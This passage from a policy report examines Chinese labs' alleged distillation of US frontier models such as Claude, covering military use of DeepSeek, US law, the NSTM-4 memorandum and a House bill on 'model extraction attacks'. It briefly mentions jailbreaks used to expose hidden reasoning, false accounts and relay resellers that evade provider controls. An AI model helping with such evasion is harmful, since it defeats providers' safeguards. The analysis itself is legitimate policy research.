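Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Cheung presents one paper as a way to hide distillation from detectors, but its title is about backdoor attacks in federated learning, where many computers train a shared model, which has little to do with copying Claude or GPT. The references for three other claims seem to be swapped. The papers also appeared a year or two after the work they describe, so they mostly cover the American models of 2023 and 2024. Cheung concludes that distillation of Western models plays an important but "not decisive" role in Chinese AI.

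The best evidence of purchases is the PLA's procurement website, since a research paper doesn't show that an army bought or used anything. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of requests over six months for tools built on DeepSeek's models. These are a tiny share of the website's notices, which number about 25,000 a day. Reuters (in the Taipei Times, 2025) counted a dozen PLA tenders that year referring to DeepSeek and only one referring to Alibaba's Qwen.

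There is less evidence of actual use. A senior aircraft designer who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters said in 2025 that the design team was using DeepSeek. Chinese police forces were testing it for video surveillance and case analysis, but according to Cheung and Lau they mostly used it to draft documents. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that the PLA unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a DeepSeek-powered system.

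In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another American think tank, finds documented state use and research for DeepSeek and Qwen, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. This only partly fits the security argument, because DeepSeek has the best-documented military use, yet Anthropic attributed far fewer exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek than to any of the other three. SCSP cautions that its diagram of a path from American APIs to Chinese state systems illustrates a mechanism and doesn't trace a chain for every model. Apart from a few small research projects, the public evidence shows Chinese forces adopting Chinese models, and how much those models gained from American ones is disputed.

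### Small models on military hardware

A drone or missile launcher may lose its connection to a data centre when an enemy jams the signal, so any model it relies on has to run on board. DeepSeek-R1 needs about 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from it needs about 3.5 gigabytes if compressed to half a byte per parameter, which a small onboard computer can hold. Police equipment has similar limits. Cheung describes engineers at the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group distilling a large security model to run on the processors inside street cameras.

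PLA researchers are not always careful in the strong claims they make for DeepSeek on such hardware. One paper that Cheung and Lau cite puts DeepSeek at about an eighth the size of GPT-4, although OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. Experts at an army academy recommended V3 over R1 for small platforms because they considered it more compact, but the two models are the same size. The experts also warned that V3 sometimes gave unstable or over-aggressive advice about targets.

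None of this requires a fake account, because anyone can download DeepSeek's small R1 student models, and a military laboratory can distill a large open-weight model, Chinese or American, on its own computers. Blocking access to Claude would therefore affect such projects mainly by slowing the development of the next open Chinese models.

### Where existing law fits badly

Providers' contracts contain the clearest rules. OpenAI forbids customers from using its outputs to "develop models that compete with OpenAI", and Anthropic has a similar ban. But these contracts bind only those who accept them, and a developer that gets outputs from a reseller or a public dataset may never have done so. An American company would also struggle to collect damages from a company whose assets are in China.

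Copyright law is a poor fit for distillation because it protects how something is expressed, not what it does. Han Shuo, a legal scholar at Xiangtan University whose work Cheung summarises, argues that distillation takes what the model does. Han concludes that the bans in the terms for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are practically unenforceable. American courts also require a human author for copyright, so text that Claude writes on its own may have no copyright to infringe.

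Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A provider sells its model's answers to millions of customers, so the answers are hardly secret. Hidden reasoning traces are more likely to qualify. American law lets people work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly, but it treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret. A developer that used false identities to extract hidden traces would therefore be in a weaker legal position than one that saved ordinary answers.

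Laws against computer hacking depend on a similar distinction. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who searched a database for an improper purpose had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database. By that reasoning, training a model on answers from a legitimate account is probably not hacking. Opening new accounts under false names after a ban is closer to hacking.

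No court has clearly settled whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property, as Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) points out. The closest cases concern human authors. In one of them, too, how the text was obtained mattered more than the training. A California court found in 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use, but let claims over pirated copies proceed. Anthropic then agreed to a proposed $1.5 billion settlement.

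### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026 Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he described actors who used proxy accounts to avoid detection and jailbreaks to expose proprietary information.

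Under the memorandum's working definition, distillation is improper when a foreign actor does it without authorization and on an industrial scale. The memorandum describes ordinary distillation as a legitimate part of the AI industry, including in the development of open-weight models. But "industrial-scale" has no obvious threshold. For example, the largest case alleged by Anthropic involved nearly 200 times as many exchanges as the smallest.

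Kratsios also conceded in the memorandum that the copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (Defense One, 2026). This is consistent with the three agencies' later claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy, since a model can depend heavily on a teacher and still perform worse than it. But the concession counts against any suggestion that a distilled model is as good as a stolen one.

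The government promised to share information about campaigns with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, criticises the memorandum for not naming those measures and for leaving out chips, which distilling companies need to use what they collect. Uncertainty about antitrust law has also hindered coordination by limiting what rival companies tell each other about suspicious accounts, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In June, a national security memorandum again named distillation as a concern and directed officials to work with companies on protecting their models (GovExec, 2026).

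### The bill in Congress

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a bill before Congress, gives a more exact definition. Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 43 votes to 0 a week later.

The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The requests must also do at least one of the following:

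- get round technical, contractual, identity or geographic controls
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials
- break terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to build or improve another model.

Because one of these is enough, a customer could commit an "attack" under its own name, and on any scale, by breaking the contract. Training that complies with the terms, or that the model's owner has authorized, doesn't count. The government could infer a customer's purpose from the volume and pattern of requests, coordination between accounts, or timing that matches another model's development schedule.

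The penalties apply to foreign "entities of concern", which include anyone in China or Russia, organisations under their control, and any other foreign person who carries out an extraction attack. The government would have 180 days to assess who has done so, and would publish a list of attackers. A committee of agencies would then vote on adding companies to the Entity List, which requires American exporters to get a licence before selling to them. The president could also freeze their assets in the United States.

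The president may freeze assets but is not required to. Just Security defends this discretion because it lets the government offer not to impose the penalty if a company stops its campaign, which it could not do if the penalty were automatic. The bill as introduced requires an Entity List vote only for attacks that come after the first assessment, so the campaigns Anthropic has already described would not trigger a vote. They could still lead to an asset freeze.

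Just Security supports sanctions but says the public record doesn't yet show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory. It expects the assessment to help fill that gap. If it does, the government would learn how much a company had gained from distillation before deciding how severely to punish it.

IAPS wants Congress to add a clause to the bill declaring that extraction is trade-secret theft, because a 2022 law already provides sanctions for significant theft of trade secrets. The request suggests that existing law may not cover distillation.

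The bill was still pending in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 20 November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China again recommended imposing costs on "illicit extraction".

### Action under existing powers

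The government can add companies to the Entity List without a new law, but it had added none over distillation by mid-October, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. The Commerce Department had already listed Zhipu AI, one of the six companies the three agencies named, in January 2025. The listing hasn't stopped Zhipu from making strong models. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that the US standards agency called Zhipu's newest model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations.

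So far the US government has relied more on diplomacy and chip restrictions. In April the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. In November the Commerce Department introduced a new rule as part of a wider tightening of Chinese companies' access to chips and American models, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months, but expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. One practical advantage of a chip rule is that officials can enforce it without deciding what counts as distillation.

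### What each definition targets

CNAS's definition is close to the memorandum's but more detailed. It covers extracting capabilities "at scale", through unauthorized access, to develop models for a foreign adversary or for companies under its jurisdiction. This includes using a stronger model to write synthetic data, reveal reasoning traces, clean data or grade another model's work. SCSP distinguishes proper from improper distillation by whether it is authorized, and describes its concern as systematic extraction that uses deception or bypasses access controls.

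| Definition | Technique | Scale | Deception | Breach of access rules | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers' terms | Any use of outputs to build a competitor | Irrelevant | Not needed | Decisive | Any customer |
| White House memorandum | Distillation | Industrial | Typical | Needed | Foreign actors, mainly Chinese |
| House bill | Any extraction used to train or improve a model | Only as evidence | Enough, not needed | Enough, including breach of contract | Foreign persons, for penalties |
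| CNAS | Four uses, including grading | Large | Enough, not needed | Needed | Developers for foreign adversaries |
| SCSP | Extraction to reproduce a rival's capabilities | Systematic | Enough, not needed | Enough if it gets round controls | Chinese companies, in its report |

All of these definitions cover more than training on token probabilities. That makes sense for a rule about access, because a developer can do as much damage with plain text. The disadvantage is that a private company's contract then determines much of what counts as improper. If Anthropic changed its terms, conduct that had been lawful could become a "model extraction attack" under the bill without a vote in Congress.

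### Three cases

The differences are easier to see in particular cases. The table assumes the university and the firm are American and the developer using the relay is Chinese.

| Case | Providers' terms | Memorandum | House bill | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University fine-tunes on Claude's outputs | Breach if the model competes | Not covered | No penalty | Not covered |
| Firm trains on an open Chinese model | Open licence applies | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
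| Developer reaches a grader through a relay | Breach | Probably, if large enough | Covered | Covered if large enough |

Suppose the university pays for Claude under its own name, collects 50,000 answers, and trains a small model on them. If the model only sorts medical notes, it hardly competes with Claude. If it is a general assistant, the project probably breaks Anthropic's terms and so could meet the bill's definition of an attack, but the bill doesn't penalise Americans. A university in Toronto that broke the same terms would become an "entity of concern", and the president could in principle freeze its American assets. That is unlikely, but the bill relies on officials' restraint to prevent it.

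The second firm resembles Inkling's developer, which used Kimi K2.5 as a teacher. The bill protects only closed models with American owners, and Kimi is neither closed nor American. Even if Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's outputs without permission, none of the definitions treats a developer that then trains on Kimi's outputs as an offender. The firm could still suffer if the government punished Moonshot. Just Security warns that an asset freeze would disrupt payments, hosting and licences, and raise hard questions for American companies that had built products on a sanctioned developer's models.

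In the third case, a developer in China uses Claude to grade its own model's attempts during reinforcement learning, sending them through a relay, a reseller that hides where requests come from. The developer's model never trains on text that Claude wrote, but CNAS still counts large-scale grading as distillation. The bill has no minimum scale, and its phrase "train, or improve" seems broad enough to include grading, although a defendant might argue that a score of 7 out of 10 doesn't extract a capability. The memorandum is the least clear because it doesn't specify how many grades would make an industrial campaign.

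The bill treats the relay's operator separately. A foreign company is a "fraudulent account network provider" if it knowingly sells accounts that let entities of concern bypass a provider's location restrictions. Since anyone in China is an entity of concern, this would include a relay that sold Claude access only to students there for homework. The label applies only to foreign entities, so it would not cover an American operator. SCSP notes that the presence of a relay doesn't prove that every customer is distilling.

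### China's response

The Chinese government denies the accusations. It faced a new one over Kimi K3 in July 2026, the month of US-China talks in Chengdu. On 27 July the state newspaper China Daily reported a warning to Washington over possible sanctions (*US warned over AI sanctions threat*). China also has some leverage over American companies that use its models. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

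The fullest Chinese argument comes from Fudan University in Shanghai, which accuses the United States of a double standard. Fudan argues that Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna both learned from text by GPT models, yet nobody accused their developers of theft. It adds that American companies also distill Chinese models, citing Cursor's Composer 2. Cursor's announcement of the model didn't mention the Chinese model Kimi, but developers then found the name "kimi-k2p5-rl" in its responses. However, Cursor had further trained Kimi's published weights, which isn't distillation. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling is a better example, and the lab named Kimi openly.

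The charge of a double standard is fair if the complaint is about distillation itself. It is a much weaker defence of using false accounts, which the Berkeley and Stanford researchers didn't need. Definitions that depend on deception or evasion largely avoid the charge. The bill is more open to the charge because it would punish a foreign developer for a simple breach of contract but leave an American one to the civil courts.

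Fudan also argues that distillation can't replace innovation, and points to DeepSeek's more efficient model designs. A student model couldn't learn those designs from a teacher's answers, though it could learn skills such as coding. Fudan also predicts that the American measures may cause a sudden rise in costs late in training and a shortage of high-quality synthetic data. This suggests that Chinese developers get something valuable from American models, even if they could eventually replace it.

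Han proposes that China reverse the American position by creating a compulsory licence, which would let Chinese developers distill foreign models for a set fee even if the owners objected. Such a law might protect a developer in Chinese courts, but it wouldn't require Anthropic to give that developer an account.

### Open-model developers in the United States

American developers of open models often use Chinese open models as teachers because of the closed models' terms, and sanctions on the Chinese developers could make that risky too. Industry groups have also complained about the burden on cloud companies, which the bill would require to check whether their customers had ties to a listed laboratory.

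The House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States has no open-weight model that matches the Chinese ones on price and performance, and it wants American developers to build one. Punishing Chinese laboratories won't by itself give those developers a better model to distill from. CNAS counts the Allen Institute's use of distillation for Olmo 3 as legitimate, and the bill exempts any training that a model's owner has authorized. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could therefore let selected American open-model projects train on their outputs without waiting for Congress, though this would help competitors whose models anyone, including a Chinese developer, could download.
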